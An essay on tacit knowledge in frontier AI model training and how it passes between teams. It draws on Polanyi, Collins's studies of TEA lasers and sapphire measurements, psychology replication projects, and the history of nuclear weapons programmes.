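# Tacit knowledge in frontier AI training and how fast it can pass between teams

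## What tacit knowledge is and where it enters a training run

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a task requires but that nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can. Explicit knowledge is recorded in text, code, drawings or data that other people can copy without the author's help. Teams that build the most capable AI models record much of what they know in code, settings and internal reports. The rest is in engineers' heads, or in habits that no one has thought to describe. A team's know-how is everything it must know to train a model, both tacit and explicit.

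The difference matters most when know-how has to move between teams. If two rival AI labs merged, each could give the other all its files on the first day. How much of each team's skill would transfer with the files depends on how much of the know-how is tacit and why it is tacit. A manager can lift a secrecy rule in an afternoon, but a trained eye may take months of shared work to pass on.

### Polanyi's idea

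The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued 2009) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), explains how this is possible. A cyclist stays upright by coordinating many small muscular acts. He relies on these acts while attending to the ride, so he can perform them without being able to list them. If he switches his attention to the acts themselves, he rides worse, much as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball.

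Polanyi accepted that researchers can recover some of this knowledge afterwards, such as by filming the movements. But he argued that a learner who has memorised these fragments must still find out how to combine them. Pupils also have to work out for themselves what an instructor's examples have in common. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but Polanyi thought this knowledge was useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside.

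He went further and held that all knowledge rests on a tacit base, because someone has to understand a formula or a map to use it. If he was right, no file is enough on its own. This is less of an obstacle between two AI labs, because their engineers have read many of the same papers and used much of the same software, so they already have most of the understanding that a file requires. The knowledge they lack is narrower, and identifying it requires a finer classification.

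### Three kinds of tacit knowledge, and five reasons it fails to travel

The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied how physicists learned to copy one another's lasers and sapphire measurements, has offered two classifications of tacit knowledge. The later one, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010), separates three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken only for social reasons, such as people keeping secrets or not noticing what a colleague needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the human body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, as the rules of a language do. Riding a bicycle takes somatic knowledge for balance and collective knowledge for getting through traffic.

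People can in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit. Collins sees no way to do this for the collective kind "as far as we can foresee", as he writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book. He also warns against assigning a whole craft to one kind. He notes that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable still depends on collective knowledge.

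Keith Taber, a science educator who reviewed the book, objected to the relational category in *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (2013). He argued that if one person knows a fact and does not mention it, the fact is explicit for her and everyone else is simply ignorant of it, so it is not tacit. This seems fair as philosophy, but Collins's view is the better one for anyone trying to move know-how. Until someone spells out relational knowledge, a newcomer can't tell it from the deeper kinds and needs contact with the person who has it.

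Taber also doubted that collective knowledge must stay tacit, since whatever cues people pick up could perhaps be written down and programmed. Collins still disagrees. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he and Thorne argue that scientists use collective knowledge to decide which papers to take seriously, and that this knowledge forms through conversation within small, closed groups of experts. The research staff of a frontier lab would fit that description fairly well.

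The older classification is more useful for working out why a particular transfer failed. Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) lists five kinds of knowledge that one scientist, A, can pass to another, B, through personal contact.

*Concealed knowledge* is knowledge that A does not pass on, either because A does not want to reveal the tricks of the trade or because a journal has no room for them. AI labs conceal a lot. In ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI*, an interview from when GPT-4 was a leading model, a speaker complained that outsiders could not properly compare GPT-4 with its rivals because no lab had published its model's architecture. Outsiders knew about GPT-4's design only from rumour and a leak on a podcast.

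*Mismatched salience* occurs when A and B focus on different variables in a difficult experiment, so A does not realise that B needs telling and B does not know what to ask. *PRAXIS* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, describes a clear case from software, in which parts of a program relied on a convention that appeared nowhere in the requirement, the function's definition or the code it depended on. The agent wrote a tidy implementation that failed every test, and it had no way to tell from what it could see that it was missing something. An engineer who inherits another lab's training code could easily face the same problem.

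*Ostensive knowledge* has to be taught by pointing, showing or touching, because words and pictures don't convey it. During training, engineers watch a curve that plots the model's prediction error. A veteran can sit beside a newcomer and point out one wobble that is harmless and another that is a warning. She could write down a numerical threshold, but it would catch only some of the warning signs.

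With *unrecognized knowledge*, A does something in a particular way without realising that it matters, and B picks up the habit on a visit without either of them noticing. For example, a team might always reshuffle its data after a crash because its first engineer did, and this might happen to keep later training stable. The team wouldn't mention it in a handover document, because nobody there thinks of it as a choice.

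Collins called the last kind *uncognized or uncognizable knowledge*. For example, people form acceptable sentences in their native language without knowing how, having learned by apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Collins left open whether science will one day explain all such abilities. The closest equivalent in AI research is probably the sense of which experiment is worth running. A senior researcher who picks two proposals out of ten may be right more often than her colleagues, but the reasons she gives afterwards would not help anyone else choose.

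The two classifications do not match exactly, and Collins has said that his earlier work mixed the three later kinds together. Concealment and mismatched salience are clearly relational, however, and they are the easiest to fix. A merger removes much of the motive for concealment, and shared work reveals the mismatches.

Tacit knowledge also does not stay tacit forever. Collins described four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. Contact between people makes some of the tacit knowledge obvious. Better science lets people state knowledge they hadn't recognized. Skills that are still tacit spread until the whole community has them. Someone may also build a "turnkey" version, a device or package that works without the skill. AI engineers have built many such packages, which is one reason to expect files to carry more know-how in their field than in the laboratories Collins studied.

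### The cost of writing it down

Some economists suspect that the subject is overblown. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to it. They divided knowledge into what people have already articulated, what they could articulate but have not, and what they cannot articulate at all. They set aside the last category as "not very interesting". Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, explains that an economist would do this because there is no decision to study when tacit knowledge cannot be codified (turned into text, code or tools).

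Cowan and colleagues based their case on the middle category, knowledge that people could write down. They argued that whether people do so depends on the costs and benefits. On this view, much so-called tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has yet had enough reason to record, and some of it is already on record. They imagined a group of researchers who know their manuals and standards (their "codebook") so well that they never open them. A visitor sees them working without documents and wrongly concludes that they are using knowledge that can't be put into words. Anyone who watches an AI team could make the same mistake.

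Codifying knowledge still takes work, as Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. The first people to codify a new activity must invent the concepts and vocabulary before they can write anything, and disagreement among them adds to the work. They then have to maintain the result, because every new entry draws on the old ones and may alter them. The benefits grow over time in a stable field, but not where practice keeps changing, as it constantly does in AI training.

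Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI models, wrote a free manual on one part of training, how to spread the work across many chips. The manual took over six months of development and a year of chip time, according to The Decoder's article *Hugging Face explains how to train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. It fills nearly 100 pages and draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips. That much work and chip time is a lot for a university group but trivial for a frontier lab, which suggests that many of the gaps in a lab's documentation exist more because the lab has other priorities than because the knowledge can't be written down.

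Language models may make tacit knowledge even easier to put into words. Methods for drawing out what experts know have usually depended on experts describing their own reasoning, which they do badly. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports a method in which a language model analyzes experts' decisions and writes down the underlying knowledge for novices to learn from. The paper also notes the long-standing problem that written knowledge can be out of date by the time anyone shares it.

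*Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* (Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall, 2002) is the best-known reply to the economists, and it makes three objections. First, facts about the world differ from skills, so an argument that works for facts need not work for skills. Second, codifying a body of knowledge almost always loses some of its original character, so it is hard to separate cleanly what can be codified from what can't. Third, codification is not always progress, and it can do harm. Kimble's article gives the example of Xerox, whose early knowledge projects recorded how the company thought its staff should work and ignored what they actually did, which later proved vital.

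For two merging labs, the disagreement is about how much knowledge would remain unwritten once writing it down becomes worthwhile. The economists have a strong point here, because a merger changes the incentives. Rivals have good reason to leave their best methods unwritten, since a document can leak and a competitor can copy it, while colleagues in one company have good reason to write them down. But people can't write down habits they don't recognize, however much the company pays, until something goes wrong and exposes them.

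### A training run, step by step

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction error, or loss. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and behaves. A training run is one continuous effort to train one model, often over weeks or months on thousands of chips. The recipe is the full set of choices behind the run, and the training stack is the software and hardware that carry it out.

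Few teams describe all this in public. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the company built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. The model is small by frontier standards, and frontier labs face problems of scale that didn't arise with SmolLM3, but the order of the work is similar.

The team begins by choosing data. Reports commonly list the main sources and the number of tokens, and open projects may release the data itself. They give much less detail about how the team decided what to leave out. Intuition is a poor guide to these decisions. For example, Hugging Face warns that scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they look like ideal material, because their narrow academic style is so unlike the varied text from which models learn best. A newcomer who received the final data mix would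 not know which promising alternatives had failed.

To settle such questions, engineers run ablations, in which they change one thing, train a small or short version of the model, and compare the results. Successful tests are often published. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the post that announced the model, reports a test of a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to each other. The more efficient form matched the standard one in a test on 100 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the final run. Engineers have to judge whether a result like that will hold at full length, and according to the playbook, promising small experiments sometimes fail to carry over. They also have to judge what to test, since there are too many possible changes to try them all, and the changes affect one another in unpredictable ways.

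Tacit knowledge also enters through the hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose and the model does not learn. The most familiar is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. The final values are easy to record and copy, but a table of them seldom shows how close each one is to making training fail, or which ones must change together if the model grows. Most teams avoid the problem by starting from a design that already works. Alibaba's first Qwen models built on the architecture of Meta's Llama, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 started from that of DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face describes this as inheriting years of accumulated knowledge. It is very close to what Collins meant by turnkey, because the borrower benefits from thousands of experiments without having to understand them.

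Then the team must spread the work over many chips, because one chip has too little memory and would take far too long. Engineers can give each group of chips different data, place different layers of the network on different chips, or split single calculations between chips, a method called tensor parallelism. This is the most thoroughly codified part of the run, because the instructions are written as code, but it is still difficult. The core of Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, has 93,000 lines, and the playbook rates it as hard for beginners. Bugs can also go unnoticed. Lewis Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, mentions one in tensor parallelism that damaged a run for days. In the abstract of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, he says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

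While people monitor the run, software automatically logs the loss and the state of every chip, so the written record of this stage is almost complete. Some teams also keep a dated logbook of what they saw and did. Interpreting these records is harder. The loss may suddenly jump, which is called a loss spike, and then recover by itself or ruin the run. Waiting too long to step in wastes expensive chip time, but stepping in too early may disturb a healthy run. Judging when to act takes practice, as diagnosis did for Polanyi's medical students, even though their textbooks described all the symptoms.

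To repair a run that has gone wrong, the team can return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and try again with a lower learning rate or without the latest batch of data. It can also start over, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM3 after 1 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the way through. A paper may mention a restart in a sentence, if at all. The theories the team considered and rejected are more likely to survive in chat messages and in the memories of the people who were working at the time.

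There can be just a few of those people. The playbook estimates that two or three engineers with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. It also says that teams learn training by doing it, so one that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model a year. If both remarks hold for larger models, much of a lab's judgement about pretraining may belong to a handful of people who have seen many runs go wrong. They would be easy to identify, and the lab could easily lose that judgement if they left.

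Post-training usually comes last, although The Information has reported that some researchers, including Amazon's David Luan, think this order makes little sense. The team shows the model good answers, trains it on people's preferences between answers, or uses reinforcement learning, which rewards it for success at a task. Teams can write down the data, the rewards and the sequence of steps, but it is harder to write down how they decide what counts as a better model. Improving one skill can weaken another, and the SmolLM3 team had to balance mathematics, code and other languages against performance in English. How much loss to accept is a judgement like the baker's about his loaf, and two labs with different products and habits may well make it differently.

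Even a team that already has all its own know-how needs time for this stage. The post-training team at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, worked on the Tülu 3 models from mid-July 2024 until their release on 21 November. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* notes that the team was building on its own earlier recipes, so it spent little of those four months catching up on internal know-how. Most of the work was absorbing new methods and data from outside.

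## How physicists learned to copy lasers and sapphire measurements

AI labs seldom let outsiders watch one team learn another's methods. Physicists have been more open, and some of the best-known evidence on tacit knowledge comes from two studies of physicists trying to reproduce what another laboratory had already done. One study concerned a laser, and the other a measurement on a small piece of sapphire.

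### A laser that nobody built from paper

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces the spread of a new gas laser from Canada to Britain. A gas laser needs an even electrical discharge through its gas, but near atmospheric pressure the current tends to collapse into a spark-like arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, avoided this by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser's axis, which kept the voltage manageable. This became known as the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure laser, or TEA laser. Origin had one running early in 1968 but kept it secret for two years. When it announced the laser in 1970, no one else had run a gas laser successfully above about half an atmosphere.

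The equipment was ordinary and cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments. A physicist who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to: a defence laboratory he called Grimbledon, another government laboratory and five university departments. He found them by asking each for the names of others. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found none. He interviewed physicists at these laboratories and later at the five North American ones from which the technique had reached Britain.

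He could tell whether a laboratory had learned the technique because the beam of a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Nobody he had spoken to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one whose laser already worked.

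Collins mapped twelve links through which the useful information had passed. Four involved a person moving for a long period, for a fellowship, a student placement or work at the source laboratory. The other eight needed only shorter contact, although learners often failed after a first visit and had to go back or telephone with more questions. The teacher also had to have built the laser. Collins twice heard of attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never made one work, and both attempts failed. A company that leaves the transfer of its methods to managers or technical writers risks the same failure.

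Part of the trouble was inductance, a circuit's tendency to resist sudden changes in current, which matters a great deal when a pulse has to be very short. The 1974 article describes a scientist at Origin who could see, only because of his past experience, that another group's laser worked thanks to its transformer's inductance, which people then thought quite insignificant. Collins described a similar problem with a wire in the interview with Physics Today. A circuit diagram doesn't normally show how long the wires should be. Physicists who worked from one naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Those who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

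*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins's work, questions whether the short leads in early lasers reflected knowledge at all. Some builders used them only because they had copied a design that had them, and nobody seems to have known that the length mattered. Interviewing the experts could not have revealed this, because they didn't know it, but anyone who copied the apparatus faithfully got short leads anyway. A team that takes over another lab's training code intact will likewise inherit details whose importance nobody has recognized, and will lose them only if it tidies the code or moves it to different chips.

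The electrodes caused the opposite problem. One design called for electrodes with a special curve, the Rogowski profile. The source laboratory supplied the equations and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which one laboratory found impossibly hard. Another British group had cut rough templates and filed the electrodes into shape, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins put the loss at perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as all the equipment for a laser might cost, and thought that cooperation would have avoided it. Either of the successful groups could have explained in one written sentence that the curve did not need to be exact.

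The study supports only limited conclusions because it covers a handful of laboratories and has no comparison group. Better connected or more determined physicists may have been more likely both to arrange visits and to get their lasers to work. Collins admitted that his field was probably "untypically suitable" for his argument, since it was experimental and so new that nobody had learned its skills as a student. He also brought his own view to the study. In Fetz and Collins (2018), *Cracking the Crystal in STS*, he recalls starting with the idea that physicists learn to build a laser much as people learn a language. He got the term "tacit knowledge" from a referee after writing the study.

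The source laboratories also did not understand their own device, so they could not have written complete instructions even if they had tried. One builder had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Another physicist said that the big lasers ran unpredictably, perhaps one day in five. A British group outside the sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

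A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always gave enough detail to prove the authors had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. A later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and directions for making the machining tool. An American university group set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. After the call, the group switched from aluminium to graphite electrodes and sent the machining to a contractor. Collins published before he knew whether the group succeeded. His study is therefore good evidence that physicists did not learn from the thin documents of 1970 and 1971, but it does not show whether they could have learned from thorough ones.

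### Withholding by friendly rivals

None of the laboratories reported being refused outright when they asked to visit another, and nearly all told Collins that anyone was welcome to look round. But hosts still held things back, some by showing only part of the apparatus. A subtler method was to answer every question but volunteer nothing, since visitors seldom knew which questions mattered. One physicist said, "I've always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins got people to admit to this only by asking detailed technical questions, and a less expert interviewer might well have concluded that the laboratories cooperated openly.

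A visiting physicist who left without the crucial detail also could not tell whether his host had hidden it or never noticed it. Lynch (2013) argues in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* that secrets deserve more attention than Collins later gave them, because they show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be.

There was no sign of military or commercial secrecy about the laser's design in Britain. The universities were competing for grants and prestige, and small laboratories feared that larger ones would pick up their ideas and make faster progress. Ignorance also limited contact somewhat, since in eight of the fifteen possible pairs among the six laboratories other than Grimbledon, the two laboratories did not know of each other's interest. But when Collins told them who the others were, they arranged no new contacts. He later deliberately passed news of one laboratory's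 useful progress to another, and nothing came of that either.

Grimbledon taught more freely than the rest, probably because it was too far ahead to fear competition. But teaching took a lot of time, and Grimbledon became harder to reach as the enquiries piled up. One of the laser's inventors reckoned that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that the demand for talks had halted his development programme for that whole year. Two merged AI labs would have the same problem, because the engineers who can best explain the last training run are usually the ones the company wants on the next.

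Personal ties strongly influenced which laboratories learned from which. Six of the twelve links grew out of earlier exchanges about other equipment, and five of the rest involved direct or indirect acquaintance. In one case, a member of the learning laboratory had been best man for someone in another department of the source laboratory. The only link that began with just a letter was fragile until students went to work at the source laboratory.

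A merger would not remove every motive for withholding information. The laser physicists competed over credit and resources, and two teams inside one company may well do the same. If they do, they might share much of what they know, but not all of it, even when ordered to share everything.

### Twenty years of doubt about sapphire

In the summer of 1999, Collins followed physicists at Glasgow University as they tried to measure the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. A team at Moscow State University had first made the measurement about twenty years earlier, and no Western group had been able to repeat it. A material's Q describes how long it rings when struck. Formally, it is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle.

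The Moscow team, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. The best Western figure was about 50 million. The crystals vibrated around 40,000 times a second, so the ringing would take nearly an hour to fall to a little over a third of its starting strength at the Moscow figure, and under seven minutes at the Western one. The difference mattered to designers of gravitational-wave detectors because mirrors that ring with a purer tone add less noise at the frequencies where a signal might appear.

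To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread or wire, clamps the ends of the loop above it, and pumps the air out of the chamber. An electric field sets the crystal ringing, and a laser tracks how fast the vibration dies away. The trouble is that energy also escapes into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air. These losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(apparatus)

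If the Western crystals were as good as Moscow's best, a reading of 50 million meant that seven-eighths of the lost energy was escaping through the apparatus, so the experimenters were mostly measuring losses in their own suspensions.

The same arithmetic made the Russian claim easier to believe than most surprising results, since almost all mistakes lower the reading rather than raise it. Western physicists still doubted it. They had few social ties with Russian groups and did not know how to rank them. They also wondered whether the Moscow team had special crystals, since early Soviet work on sapphire had been for cruise missile guidance systems. The team apparently did nothing to settle the question.

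The Glasgow group went to Moscow for a week in the summer of 1998. Soon afterwards a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group spent three weeks testing it on twenty different suspensions but never measured a Q above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. He brought another one in the summer of 1999. After spending 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. They got a similar result from an American-grown crystal, which was evidence against the idea that only Russian sapphire would work. A member of the Glasgow group then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

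Checkhov's visits had changed many things at once. He used much shorter suspensions, so the loop was less likely to pick up the crystal's vibration. He halved the two and a half hours Glasgow had spent pumping out air before each run, and kept the best vacuum for the final measurement. He adjusted the clamp again and again by tiny amounts. He replaced Glasgow's steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk thread, which needed just the right amount of grease. One way he greased it was to run it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method but found it worked only with some people's skin, so their notebook included entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread".

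Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) retold the story mainly as one about grease, but nobody separated the effect of the grease from those of the other changes. The leader of the Glasgow team thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value once several runs in a morning had agreed on it, whereas Checkhov would go on for days, varying the set-up slightly, before he believed such a result.

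Much of the method was already in print. The Moscow team's book, which had appeared in English in 1985, recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread met the crystal. It also had a diagram with a very short suspension, though a reader could easily have taken that for a schematic sketch. Readers could not learn from the book how much each detail mattered or how much care was enough. Collins sorted these lessons by his five reasons and found none of the deepest, uncognizable kind, because both groups already shared the general language of physics.

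After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow group was convinced that the Russian results were right, although they had never seen a high Q. They had seen how carefully the Russians worked, and later they watched Checkhov predict which changes would make a reading better or worse. They stayed convinced through months of failure, and even after the news about the wrong piece of sapphire. Collins remarks that a similar run of excuses would almost have disproved a claim about the paranormal. Trust kept the group trying long enough to succeed, but it could just as easily have kept them working on a mistake, and one successful case doesn't show how often that happens.

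AI engineers need less of this kind of faith, since anyone can test a finished model and see that the lab's methods work as a whole. But they still have to take much about the individual methods on trust. If a new colleague insists that an odd step in the data preparation is essential, testing the claim may be expensive, and the team will probably decide based on its opinion of the colleague.

The twenty-year delay is a poor guide to how long the learning takes. Collins attributes only part of it to missing tacit knowledge, and the Cold War kept the groups apart for much of that time. Once they were in touch, Glasgow needed about three weeks of shared work spread over roughly a year, plus its own practice in between. Success was also possible without contact. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication with a tungsten wire.

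Collins also proposed an easy remedy, which is to publish how hard a result was to get. His invented example is a team that needed 17 months and about 165 runs to succeed the first time and now needs around seven runs for each new sample. Someone who knows those figures will not give up after ten failures. An AI lab could put the same information in a handover document, since its records will normally show how many runs a method took to get working.

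### Psychologists who tried to follow the protocol

Scientists now share far more of their methods than the laser builders did, so written instructions may work better today. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, studied 16 Dutch projects that set out to repeat well-known studies, mostly in psychology. They interviewed all the lead researchers and about 20 of their colleagues, observed six of the experiments, and examined about 200 documents.

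Many of the replicators expected to follow the original procedure step by step but found the instructions vague or ambiguous, and many had to consult the original authors. One researcher, under the pseudonym Celine, praised the original paper for its detail but said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. Her case is closer to AI than the laser story is, because the missing knowledge was about processing data on a computer and involved no manual skill. Her team also found that one of the original results held up under the old method of analysis but disappeared under a newer one that they considered better practice. Engineers who try to improve an inherited training stack could easily see earlier results disappear in the same way.

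Other skills did need practice in person. One assistant had to learn to be strict and cold enough to put participants under stress, which she did by copying her supervisor. Others had to get a feel for a sensitive eye tracker. But people filled many gaps from a distance. A manager who coordinated a laboratory's part in several large replications told Brenninkmeijer and colleagues that even recently written protocols needed clarification, which he got from their authors in writing or by video call. Collins warned in Physics Today that remote contact works reasonably well only when people already know each other. His own surveys supported this, but he said the numbers were small. For two AI labs in different cities, this evidence suggests that the teams should meet early and can do much of the rest by call and message.

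The biggest change since the 1970s is in how scientists decide whether a copy has succeeded. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues found that most of the arguing now happens before anyone collects data, when teams publicly register what will count as a success. In one project, the original study had reported that 98% of participants behaved as predicted, and the team debated whether to require 75% or 50% in the repeat. They settled on 75%, partly because they thought reviewers would find 50% too lenient. Even after registration, one team running a study across several laboratories agreed on the data but argued at length over whether they could call the result a replication.

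Psychologists can't settle such arguments by checking whether a laser makes a wall smoke, which limits what they can learn about know-how from a failed copy. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports attempts to repeat 274 published claims, using the original materials where available and samples large enough to detect the original effects. The claims held up in 55% of cases. Some of the failures may be due to missing skill, but in others the original finding may have been a fluke.

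Pretraining is more like building a laser, because two teams can train on the same data and compare the loss. Post-training is often more like psychology, because labs may disagree about what counts as a better model. Two merging labs could borrow the psychologists' practice and agree in advance which results would show that one team had learned the other's method.

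## Whether nuclear weapons knowledge can be copied or lost

The physicists Collins studied worked in small groups, with equipment that fitted in one room. A nuclear weapons programme takes a large organization several years, so it resembles a frontier lab more closely. Historians also know roughly when each national programme began, what help it had and when it succeeded, which gives some idea of how useful plans, spies and visiting experts were.

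*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi, argues that knowing the physics isn't enough to build a nuclear weapon. Most people had assumed that nobody could "uninvent" the bomb, since the physics is in any university library. But building one also takes skills, which last only as long as people practise them and train successors, even though widely held documents will survive almost anything. If weapons work stopped for, say, two generations, a state that wanted to start again would have to rediscover part of what the first designers had learned, even if it had all their drawings.

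### What the designers could not write down

The first designers of nuclear weapons badly misjudged their task, according to the text reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists understood the principles well enough but underestimated the engineering. As MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded, some of what the physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge from other trades, so the growth in staff does not measure tacit knowledge alone.

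By the late 1980s, weapons designers did much of their work with computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, which they called codes. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, including computing specialists, and found broad agreement that the codes were not enough. The codes left out some of the physics and approximated the rest, so designers adjusted them to fit the results of past tests. Sometimes nobody knew why a code gave the right answer. Designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the actual yield came within 25% of it.

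Designers made up the difference with what they called judgement, a feel for which results to trust and which small changes would matter. One of them tried to write it all down in a classified textbook but gave up because, he said, "It's too dynamic". New designers learned by working beside senior ones, taking about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish their training. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty.

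The people who made the parts also had knowledge that wasn't written down, because specifications were never complete and production workers learned how to fill the gaps. For each weapon system, designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 requests a month from plant staff who wanted to know whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered.

A voluntary three-year pause in testing that began in 1958 suggests that weapon designers can become overconfident without feedback. Two people who remembered the pause told MacKenzie and Spinardi that designers came to trust their calculations more, especially the younger designers after some senior staff had left. A later test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated one effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons. AI engineers run a similar risk when they rely on small experiments to predict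 the results of a full-scale run that they can seldom afford to repeat.

The designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because a permanent ban on testing was under discussion and many of them opposed it. MacKenzie and Spinardi took this seriously, but noted that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. A harder problem is that most of their interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons with little margin for error. Simpler designs leave more room for error, so the interviews may exaggerate how much judgement a beginner would need.

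### Copying from plans and from people

The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected show no sign that later programmes were much quicker than the first, as they should have been if drawings were enough to build a weapon. South Africa's date is for its first weapon, which it did not test, and the others are for first test explosions.

| Programme | Work began | First fission weapon | Years | Contact with an earlier team | Tried to copy a design |
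|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Not known | Not known |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Not known | Not known |

The Soviet team had a detailed description and diagram of the first American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, decided that copying it would be safer than using their own design. Officials questioned his request for 70 people to staff the design centre, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that the stolen information hardly reduced the experimental work, because his people had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

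Besides information, Britain had more than twenty people from its wartime mission who had worked across the divisions of Los Alamos, some of them in central roles. They had to leave their written records behind, so they compiled a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly, but they knew much less about how to make the parts. In 1944 planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, with over 1,000 of them on weapons.

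The British also changed the design, because they had different safety requirements for carrying the bomb by air. Each change required new calculations and trials. An AI team that adapts another lab's recipe to its own chips or products may likewise end up with an unproven method.

The years in the table, however, cover more than learning, because every programme also had to produce its own nuclear material, usually a far larger job than designing the weapon. Britain's weapons programme had trouble getting other government bodies to release skilled staff, and the programmes differed greatly in urgency and funding. MacKenzie and Spinardi ruled out any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a nuclear weapon". It would be just as wrong to use the British figure as a forecast for two AI labs.

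Livermore is a better comparison, because it could draw on the existing American stock of material. It opened in September 1952, and staff with the right clearances could read everything Los Alamos had produced. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and a third in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. Its first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. Dennis uses these failures in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* to show how hard the work was even for well-trained people with full access to the files.

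But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so the failures don't show that it could not have followed a proven design. They may be better evidence of how it used its access. Los Alamos staff resented criticism from Livermore's founder, Edward Teller, and felt they had not received due credit for the first thermonuclear explosion. Their managers treated the new laboratory correctly and gave it some technical help, but working together in person was not always easy. Two AI labs that had just merged could likewise share their files while some of their staff resented each other.

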